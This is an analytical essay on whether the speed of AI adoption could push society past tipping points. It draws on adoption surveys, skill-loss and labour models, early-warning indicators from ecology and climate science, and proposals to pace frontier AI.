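ChatGPT had about 250 million weekly users in October 2024 and 800 million a year later, according to OpenAI announcements listed in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion. The user base therefore grew by a factor of 3.2 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. Growth was uneven within the second year, since OpenAI passed 1 billion in August and cited 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December OpenAI still reported just over 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users.

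These are the company's own counts, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about five years.

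Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, up from around 30 per cent in February. Among firms with one to four employees, 23.3 per cent did. Because most firms are small, the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. An AI-assisted news summary, The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026), cites a Census working paper that found 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

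The survey's wording has changed twice, so longer comparisons can mislead. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12 per cent of the largest firms said yes that September. The share had more than tripled by October 2026, but much of the increase came from the broader question introduced in between. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, and Willison wonders whether that will also change the answers.

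Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms were actively using AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. A society's adoption level could be 4, 22 or 69 per cent, depending on whether one counts hours, firms in the Census survey or firms in the executives' survey. Hours are the most suitable of these measures for the skill-loss models, since people lose practice by the hour.

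### How fast work changes

Few firms have reorganised after adopting AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme. The share using AI rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the owners who used AI, 84 per cent said it had not changed their workforce, and about 74 per cent had no formal policy on employees' use of it. Graduates of a business course probably adopt new tools sooner than other owners, so these figures likely overstate adoption in general.

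Yotzov and colleagues found something similar in larger economies. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent.

These numbers could mean that firms are partway through a slow reorganisation that will eventually be thorough, or that they have settled into the shallow use that Ercole's model of hospital doctors describes, in which nobody reorganises because their colleagues haven't. The share of firms that move from using AI to integrating it each year would show which is happening, but neither survey follows the same firms for long enough to measure it.

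### How long adaptation takes

The figures for adaptation are older and patchier, and hardly any two of them measure the same thing.

| Process | Best available figure | What the figure describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing an unpractised skill | half-life of 50 days to 35 weeks, or decades for pilots | share of unaided skill |
| Changing occupation | 7 to 15 per cent of the remaining adjustment a year | response of workers in Fan's model |
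| Completing a university degree | three or four years | one cohort of students |
| Making law | about seven years | the EU's rules for high-risk AI, from proposal to application |
| Reorganising factories around electricity | about 40 years | time until electric motors supplied half of factory power |

The half-lives for skill come from the assumptions and single declines discussed earlier, and the pilots' rate of decline gives a half-life of 29 years. No one has measured how quickly people relearn skills after years of reliance, which determines whether a population can recover.

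For occupations, the figure in the table is a rough inference from Fan's scenario of fast AI adoption. If workers close between 75 and 95 per cent of the remaining gap in the two decades after the first adjustment, they close 7 to 15 per cent of what is left each year. Fan's estimates also show that workers would seem hardly to adapt if observed for only a year or two. The yearly response of job moves to wages corresponds to an elasticity of 0.07, while the long-run elasticity for employment is about 3.12 when all occupations are treated as equally easy to move between, and about 1.10 for moves between kinds of skill.

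Training has a built-in delay. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, graduated in the summer of 2026, by which time ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. Universities can change a syllabus in the meantime, but employers who want graduates of a redesigned degree have to wait for its first full cohort to finish. Among the Goldman Sachs respondents, 77 per cent said more training and resources would help them.

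The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law came into force in August 2024. The law's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Some of the delay gives firms and standards bodies time to prepare, so a regulator could shorten the legal timetable without shortening the time firms need.

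### Electricity, computers and the internet

Earlier technologies suggest how long reorganisation takes once the tool exists. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took roughly two more decades to supply half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until the old building wore out.

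Households took up computers faster. About 8 per cent of American households had one in 1984 and 51 per cent in 2000. The internet had around a billion users in 2005, some 16 per cent of the world's population, about 14 years after the web opened to the public. ChatGPT reached a similar share, about one person in seven, in under four years.

That last comparison favors ChatGPT a little, because it spread over networks and phones that people already had, but its uptake was still the fastest of the three by a wide margin. The comparison with factories is less favorable to AI. The share of American firms using generative AI has risen from very little to about a fifth in four years. That is faster than the spread of electric motors, but answering yes to a survey question is a far weaker test of adoption than running half a factory's machines on them. There is no reliable data series yet on the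 share of production that depends on AI, which would be the closest equivalent to David's measure.

### The dispute over how fast AI diffuses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think that history is a good guide. They separate progress in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations learn to use the products and adjust to them. They argue that diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions adapt, so AI's large effects will take decades. They respond to figures such as ChatGPT's by saying that most users spend little time on it. The 1.5 hours a week that Yotzov and colleagues found fits this well.

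If they are right, diffusion cannot run ahead of adaptation, because adaptation is part of it, and this limits the gap between AI and society. The argument seems persuasive for hospitals, factories and courts, where using a tool seriously means redesigning the work. It is much less persuasive for skill. A student can have ChatGPT write an essay without any change at the school, and a junior programmer can stop writing code by hand before the employer has a policy. In those cases people adopt first and institutions adapt later, so a gap can open. The Goldman Sachs figures, with 86 per cent using AI and most users working without a formal policy, seem to fit this second pattern better.

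Others think that AI is speeding up its own development, which would leave less time to adapt whatever institutions do. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it by October 2026 to AI assistance.

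The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks some of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

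According to the METR report, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet measured progress roughly doubled. Staff may overestimate their gains, or the parts of the process that AI doesn't speed up may limit the overall gain. Either way, the organisation gained much less than its staff reported, even though Anthropic is about as well placed as any company to use AI. That is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

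The acceleration matters more for tipping the closer society already is to its critical rate. Suppose society is at 60 per cent of that rate and faster benchmark progress translates fully into a faster driver. Any speed-up above 1.67 times would then push it past the critical rate. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is above that threshold, and the estimate of 1.4 is below it. If society were at 30 per cent of the critical rate, even a speed-up of 2.9 times would leave it below that rate.

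Some forecasters expect much more than a doubling. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to the article, most people who share her concerns think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than months, and Cotra herself wants far more and better evidence. It also takes a separate argument to show that faster research would lead to faster diffusion. The most likely one is that a sufficiently capable system could do a whole job, or redesign a workplace by itself, so firms would no longer have to reorganise slowly around a tool. That would take judgement on open-ended problems, where METR found models weakest in its November tests. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this result did not surprise him.

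### Slow automation in a model built on data

Automation might also slow down for a reason that has little to do with institutions. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that AI needs data about a task to get good at it, and that doing the task produces this data. Firms use machines for every task where machines are cheaper than people. As data builds up, machines get better at the tasks they already do and take over new ones, so the data workers produce helps machines replace them.

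The outcome depends on $\sigma$, how easily one task can substitute for another, and $\eta$, the returns to additional data. If $\sigma \le 1/\eta$, machines end up doing almost all tasks, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. If $\sigma$ is larger, capital can concentrate in the few tasks with plenty of data, automation stays partial and wages keep growing. When data from each task is useful for neighbouring tasks and these links eventually connect the whole economy, full automation follows in both cases.

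Full automation takes a very long time, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time rather than exponentially. Suppose people do half of all tasks in year 10 and a quarter in year 20. Under a power law, they would still do 12.5 per cent in year 40 and 6 per cent in year 80, compared with 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent under an exponential decline. People keep these last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines could.

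The slow decline offers limited reassurance because it describes the end of the process. Farboodi and colleagues say that automation can be rapid early on, especially within a core of sectors that produce a lot of data for one another. Rate-induced tipping happens during the fastest stretch, so a slow later stage doesn't prevent it. The result also assumes a fixed amount of capital. When they let capital accumulate, the loop produces explosive growth in finite time, although long-run wages still stagnate.

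### The calculation that is wanted

By the earlier gap formula, a system with adaptation rate $\alpha$ ends up $r/\alpha$ behind a driver that moves at speed $r$. With $G$ for the largest gap that the system can tolerate, the number that would settle the matter is

$$\frac{r}{\alpha G}.$$

A steady, open-ended rise will eventually tip the system if the value is above 1. If it is well below 1, the speed of the rise is not dangerous by itself.

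The labour market comes closest to providing the inputs for this comparison. The table gives an adaptation rate of 7 to 15 per cent a year. At that rate, if labour demand shifts evenly over 40 years, roughly the pace of automation since 1985, the backlog of workers still to move peaks at 17 to 34 per cent of all the workers who will eventually move. If a shift of the same size takes five years, as in Fan's scenario for AI, the backlog peaks at 70 to 84 per cent, which is 2.5 to 4 times as large.

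The range is also evidence about $G$. American workers went through the slower change without the labour market collapsing, so the market can tolerate a backlog of at least a sixth to a third of a shift that size. A backlog of 70 to 84 per cent would be much larger, and nobody knows whether the market could tolerate it. Fan's model can't be used to find out, because it has a single equilibrium. The speed in Fan's scenario is also an assumption, and surveys of firms have so far found nothing close to it.

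Outside the labour market, the calculation fails earlier because the speeds are measured in different units. The EU's high-risk rules will take at least 80 months from proposal to application. In that time, AI time horizons would grow more than 2,000-fold if they doubled every seven months, and about a million-fold if they doubled every four. Neither number measures how badly the rules will fit the technology when they take effect. Researchers would have to measure that misfit directly, for instance as the share of harmful uses that existing rules fail to cover, and track it over several years. The change in that share would give $r$ and $\alpha$ in the same unit.

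The tolerance is even harder to estimate. In the example from Frigerio and colleagues, it is the safety margin of 0.325, but they chose the parameters behind that figure for illustration. For a real profession, researchers would need to know how much unaided skill its members can lose before they can no longer train their successors. Professions that have already lost skills could provide some evidence, if researchers can find cases where the loss reversed itself and cases where it didn't.

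Even if someone finds a common unit and a tolerance, the adoption figures are an unreliable measure of $r$, though they are the best data available, because society partly chooses how fast it adopts AI. A firm may hold back because its staff aren't trained, in which case slow adoption is a sign that adaptation is limiting the change. A school may ban AI tools, which both slows adoption and protects skill. Adoption growth of half a percentage point a month could therefore come from a slow driver, or from a fast driver and a system that is resisting it. In the second case, adoption could become much faster if the resistance gave way.

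Adoption can also be low because it is measured early. During the fast rise in Lambiotte's simulations, a survey taken when the benefit was 1 would have found a minority using AI, even though the population was already past the fold and heading for near-complete reliance.

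## Watching for tipping and choosing what to change

Nobody can yet calculate how close society is to a critical rate, because the tolerance and most of the speeds are unknown. Ecologists and climate scientists face the same problem, and some look instead for signs of trouble in a system's everyday fluctuations.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The usual sign is critical slowing down. As a driver approaches a fold, the valley floor flattens, and the ball takes longer to roll back after each small push. If the recovery rate is $k$ and the shocks are weak, frequent and of constant strength $\sigma$, then

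$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-k\,\Delta t}.$$

Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one taken a time $\Delta t$ earlier. When $k$ falls, disturbances last longer, so they accumulate and consecutive readings become more alike. The numbers below are for the ball in two valleys, with readings half a time unit apart.

| Tilt | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with no tilt | Autocorrelation |
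| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.37 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
| 0.385 (fold) | 0 | no limit | 1 |

An analyst can use both indicators without knowing the system's equations, by removing the slow trend from a record, calculating the indicators in a moving window, and checking whether they rise. Thompson and Sieber (2011), in *Predicting climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, review early attempts to do this with ancient climate records. They highlight sediment cores from the tropical Pacific, in which autocorrelation gave an "excellent" prediction of the cooling that ended the ice-free "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago.

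Tests of this kind can mislead because they start from events that researchers already know happened. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems whose conditions and stability never changed, and picked out the ones that crashed by chance. The crashed systems were more likely than the survivors to show rising variance or autocorrelation. An analyst who studies only crashes can therefore find apparent warning signs in systems that were not losing stability.

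False alarms are common even when the danger is a fold. In simulations, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) set its tests to catch 90 per cent of approaching shifts. When no shift was approaching, variance still gave an alarm 49 per cent of the time, and a likelihood-based signal did so 55 per cent of the time. If one in 20 monitored systems were approaching a fold, only about one variance alarm in 11 would be correct.

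*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), the most recent field test, examined whether honeybee colonies can tip in a way that produces slowing down, whether the available data can reveal it, and whether the signal helps predict collapse. Models of the colonies showed that they can tip in this way. Simulated records of 10,000 days gave statistically significant trends, but a year of data was often too little. Temperature records from real hives also showed the expected trends, but these barely separated colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

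### Fast drivers and sudden shocks

The faster a driver changes, the less warning there is before tipping. In their experiments with the heated duct, Pavithran and Sujith took the warning to begin when autocorrelation passed 0.4. The time left before the loud oscillation scaled as the ramp speed to the power −0.76, so a tenfold faster ramp left about a sixth of the time. Variance was less useful, because it rose sharply only when the oscillation was already starting.

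Rate-induced tipping poses a more basic problem. The valley moves but keeps its shape, so Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect autocorrelation or variance to rise. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, found that both do rise, but late. They used the one-valley model with a driver that speeds up, then slows down and stops. At a speed parameter of 1.25, just below the critical value of 4/3, the system did not tip without noise, but weak noise tipped about 36 per cent of runs. When the driver was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only begun to rise and variance had hardly changed. Most escapes came about 1.5 time units later, so the indicators still gave some warning.

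The indicators rise because a lagging system sits partway up the side of the valley, where the slope steepens more gradually than at the bottom. In the one-valley model with $\mu = 1$, a system behind a steadily moving driver recovers at rate $2\sqrt{1-r}$, which falls from 2 when the driver is still to 1 when it moves at three-quarters of the critical rate. This slowing depends on the shape of the valley. In the model of institutions by Vasconcelos and colleagues, shocks to the gap between an institution and its conditions fade at the adaptation rate $\alpha$ however large the gap is, so monitoring the gap would give no warning of a collapse. The institution's performance does recover more slowly as the gap widens, at a rate of 1.2 instead of 2 when the gap is 0.8.

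A rise in the indicators is also not proof of danger. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) found clear increases in both indicators before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, but warned that changes in the noise can produce the same increases. According to *Early warning signals* (2013), slowing down also sometimes appears when no transition is approaching.

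Purely noise-induced tipping may give no warning, since the system's stability doesn't change before the shock arrives. For this reason, Ditlevsen and Johnsen took the lack of rising variance before abrupt warmings in the last ice age as evidence that noise had caused them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, suggest watching for flickering, in which a system jumps briefly into the other state and back. Flickering can reveal that a second state exists, but a single large shock comes without this warning.

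### Newer methods

Several groups have trained neural networks to recognise tipping from simulated examples. Yu Huang, Niklas Boers and colleagues did this for rate-induced tipping in 2024. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports that such networks outperform the classical indicators on rate-induced and noise-induced tipping. It also reports that the 2024 network could predict tipping only a fixed time ahead. The 2025 paper removes that restriction for models of the Atlantic circulation and covers all three kinds of tipping together.

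*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes TipPFN, a network trained on about a million synthetic tasks. The tasks all involved folds or other losses of stability, not rate-induced tipping. TipPFN estimates how close a system is to its critical point, and it can also use "context", meaning past runs of the same system with their outcomes. The table gives the chance that a method ranks a run that will tip above one that won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

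| Rate-induced system | Variance | Huang's network | TipPFN, no past runs | TipPFN, two past runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bautin oscillator | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Saddle-node model | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Peat soil | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Atlantic circulation | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

Across all 15 datasets, TipPFN averaged 0.68 without past runs and 0.86 with two, compared with 0.57 for variance. With two past runs, it scored 0.82 on recordings of brain activity before epileptic seizures, but only 0.52 on data from a noisy laboratory burner. The comparison somewhat favours TipPFN, because it could use several measured variables while the older methods could use only one, and Sevinchan and colleagues report each method at the settings that gave it the best average over these same datasets.

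The column without past runs is the relevant one for AI, since no society has gone through this change and tipped. In that column, TipPFN did worse than guessing on two of the four rate-induced systems.

*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) approximates a system's behaviour with a few simple patterns, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate, and measures the approximation's error. For rate-induced tipping, the method includes the driver in the calculation, so the error grows when the system stops following its moving stable state.

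They tested the new indicator on four small models and on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, where runs that tipped and runs that didn't had the same forcing at different speeds. Variance rose in both groups, but the indicator rose much faster in the runs that tipped. They also applied it to ten runs of a NASA climate model. Two of those runs ended with a much weaker circulation, and the indicator rose markedly in both around 2150. Two cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

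The method needs a record of the right driver, and Nathaniel and colleagues found that some drivers were far more informative than others. They also concede that a rise is hard to interpret without comparable runs that did not tip.

### What to measure for AI

The main obstacle to using any fluctuation-based method on society is that it needs long records. Telling a tilt of 0 from a tilt of 0.3 at the usual 95 per cent level, by comparing two periods, takes roughly 70 recovery times of data, even with perfect, continuous measurement. That is about 16 months for a system that recovers in a week, and 350 years for an institution that recovers in five years.

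Measuring how long people take to recover from each AI outage is more practical. Repeated measurements would show whether recovery is slowing, and they wouldn't require a long record of small fluctuations.

Researchers would also need to test the same people without AI every few months, on the same kinds of task, and record how many hours they use AI. A survey that draws a new sample each time can't show whether individuals are losing skill or whether different people are answering. Researchers should record the spread of scores as well as the average, because the average alone can hide a split between high and low scorers.

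The series for the driver should track how much more an hour of AI-assisted work is worth, after costs, than an unaided hour on the same task. Researchers also need comparison groups, such as school districts or firms that adopt the same tools several years apart, because these are the closest available equivalent to the runs that did not tip.

### Matching the response to the mechanism

Until such data exist, governments have to choose responses without being sure which kind of tipping they might face, and a response that prevents one kind may only postpone another.

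| Response | Threshold-crossing | Noise-induced | Rate-induced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the driver | postpones | lowers the risk during the change | prevents, if slow enough |
| Cap the driver's level | prevents, below the fold | lengthens the wait | prevents, if the total change is small |
| Speed up adaptation | prevents only if it moves the fold | lengthens the wait | prevents, if fast enough |
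| Widen the basin | moves the fold | lengthens the wait | raises the critical rate |
| Reduce or decorrelate shocks | little effect | lengthens the wait | restores some safety margin |
| Shorten a temporary excess | prevents, if short enough | lowers the risk | may cause a shift on the way back |

Slowing the driver's approach to a fold helps only if people use the extra time. A cap on the driver can prevent tipping and still be the wrong choice. In the version of Frigerio and colleagues' skill-loss model that has a delayed protective response, keeping the benefit of AI below 0.925 would prevent the shift. But if the response eventually cancels any rise, a slow enough increase is safe at every level, and the cap unnecessarily gives up all the benefit above 0.925.

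When tipping is rate-induced, adapting faster has the same effect as slowing the driver, but only if the response is strong enough. In that example, cutting the response lag from five years to two and a half doubles the safe rate of increase from 0.065 to 0.13 a year.

Widening the basin means increasing the disturbance that a society can absorb, for example by having people regularly practise without AI. This response is the least likely to be wasted if the diagnosis is wrong, but its effect may differ from what its supporters expect. Suppose such practice lets long-term AI users keep half of full skill instead of none. In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, the benefit level at which the low-use state vanishes then rises only from 0.925 to about 0.96, while the level below which the high-use state vanishes rises from 0.325 to about 0.79. The practice would therefore do little to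 prevent the shift to high use, but at a benefit of 0.6 it would make the shift reversible.

Decorrelating shocks means making them hit fewer people at once, for instance by spreading schools and hospitals over several AI suppliers. In a large population, halving the correlation between people's disturbances roughly halves the variance of the average disturbance. For the ball at a noise strength of 0.3, that lengthens the average wait before it tips from about 1,150 time units to about 300,000. With heavy-tailed shocks and $\alpha = 1.5$, the same reduction lengthens the wait by only about 70 per cent. Decorrelating shocks does almost nothing to prevent tipping at a fold. Removing every disturbance could do harm, because in simulations by Park and colleagues, outages preserved skill by forcing people to practise.

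Shortening a temporary excess, such as a period of unusually cheap AI tools, helps if the driver has passed a fold. But it is the wrong response if the system has already followed a moving stable state, because suddenly returning the driver to its earlier level can itself cause a shift.

### Is any speed safe?

Slowing down might hardly help at all, according to Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*. They modelled ten real networks of plants and pollinators, with between 22 and 95 species each. In every network, a state in which all species survive and an extinction state were both stable over the range they studied. They drew 100,000 random starting states that would survive if conditions stayed fixed, then raised the pollinators' death rate at speed $r$ and counted how many ended in extinction. A simple formula fitted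 the results:

$$\Phi(r) = B\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,(\kappa_{\max}-\kappa_{\min})}{r}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability of tipping, and the death rate rises from $\kappa_{\min}$ to $\kappa_{\max}$. The constant $B$ is the probability of tipping when the change is instant. It ranged from 7 per cent in a South African network to 88 per cent in an Argentine one. Panahi and colleagues conclude that the probability climbs steeply as soon as the rate of change exceeds zero, and that only a rate of "practically zero" avoids tipping.

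Their formula is more encouraging than that. The fraction inside the exponential is $C$ times the duration of the change, so the risk halves each time the change lasts a fixed amount longer. In the American network, where $B = 0.55$ and $C = 0.19$, slowing the change from $r = 0.1$ to $r = 0.01$ cuts the probability from about 40 per cent to 2 per cent, and halving the speed again takes it below 0.1 per cent. Across the ten networks, the change must last between 24 and 92 time units to cut the risk to a hundredth of its instant-change value. In that time a plant population growing freely at the model's basic rate could double about 10 to 40 times.

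The part of the result that holds generally is that some random starting points lie so close to the basin boundary that even a very slow change can tip the system. The one-valley model shows the same pattern. A settled system is safe up to the critical rate of 1, but if the system starts at a random point between floor and ridge, an endless change tips about 0.25 per cent of starts at a rate of 0.01, 2.6 per cent at 0.1 and 15 per cent at 0.5.

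For AI, the finding therefore carries over only if society has two stable states and is far from settled in its present one. The second condition is plausible, since people's habits and skills are already changing. If it holds, the risk falls steadily as change slows, with no sharp threshold, and helping people recover from one disruption before the next can be as valuable as slowing the spread of AI.

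### Proposals to pace the frontier

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* both concern how fast the most capable AI models improve. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate.

Of these, only coordination on pace would slow the driver directly. It could prevent rate-induced tipping and would postpone a fold. Cooperation between countries matters because the fastest supplier sets the driver's speed. One company that slows alone may therefore change little. Embedded evaluators would see what the models can do, but not how well schools, firms and courts tolerate change and recover from it, because that happens outside the companies.

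Slower progress at the frontier would also leave today's models in use. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 4 per cent of a working week, so use could grow tenfold without any new model. If existing tools are good enough to make people stop practising, slowing the frontier would come too late to prevent that part of the change.

In the gap model, a system that has been following a steady driver lags by $r/\alpha$, and a pause lets it catch up. If institutions close the gap at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year ($\alpha = 0.5$), a two-year pause shrinks the lag to 37 per cent of its old size. At 10 per cent a year, a plausible rate for workers changing occupations, the lag shrinks only to 82 per cent. If progress then resumes at its old speed, the lag grows back.

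The result is worse if developers keep accumulating computing power and ideas during the pause and release everything at the end. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a full catch-up after two years leaves the lag 37 per cent larger than with no pause. A pause protects a society only if the later rise is also gradual, or if people use the time to raise $\alpha$ or the tolerance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to diffuse slowly, prioritise resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour strengthening society's ability to cope with unexpected developments over restricting who can have powerful models, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience raises the denominator of the ratio $r/(\alpha G)$ and pacing lowers the numerator, so cutting the driver's speed by a third has the same effect on the ratio as raising $\alpha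 G$ by half. Resilience also helps against shocks, but schools and regulators need years to build it, and society may tip first if the driver is fast. The two approaches are mostly compatible, though they compete for political attention.

### What slowing costs

Delay postpones the benefits of AI along with the risks. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years. If the gain levelled off there, delaying it by one year would cost about 1.4 per cent of one year's output. Suppose, for illustration, that tipping would reduce output by 5 per cent for 50 years. Ignoring discounting, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of tipping by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If the eventual gain were 20 per cent, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 8 points. These sums leave out deaths that earlier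 medical advances could prevent, and harms that don't appear in output, such as a loss of political influence.

Delay can also add risk if the system is safer after the change than during it. In the earlier example of a driver that rises by 10 units in the one-valley model with a noise strength of 0.5, suppose that the shocks stop once the change is complete. The chance of tipping during the change falls from about 1 per cent at a quarter of the critical rate to about 0.3 per cent at 7 per cent of that rate. At still slower rates it rises again because the system is exposed to shocks for longer, reaching about 7 per cent at a thousandth of the critical rate. Someone who believes that more capable AI would soon make society better at absorbing shocks therefore has a coherent reason to oppose a very slow path, but not to prefer the fastest one.

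Narayanan and Kapoor object on different grounds, arguing that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. The tipping models partly support this objection, because if there is no second stable state, slowing diffusion can ease the transition but there is no lasting shift to prevent. The models don't support the stronger claim that speed is harmless, because nobody has yet made the measurements that would show whether a second state exists.
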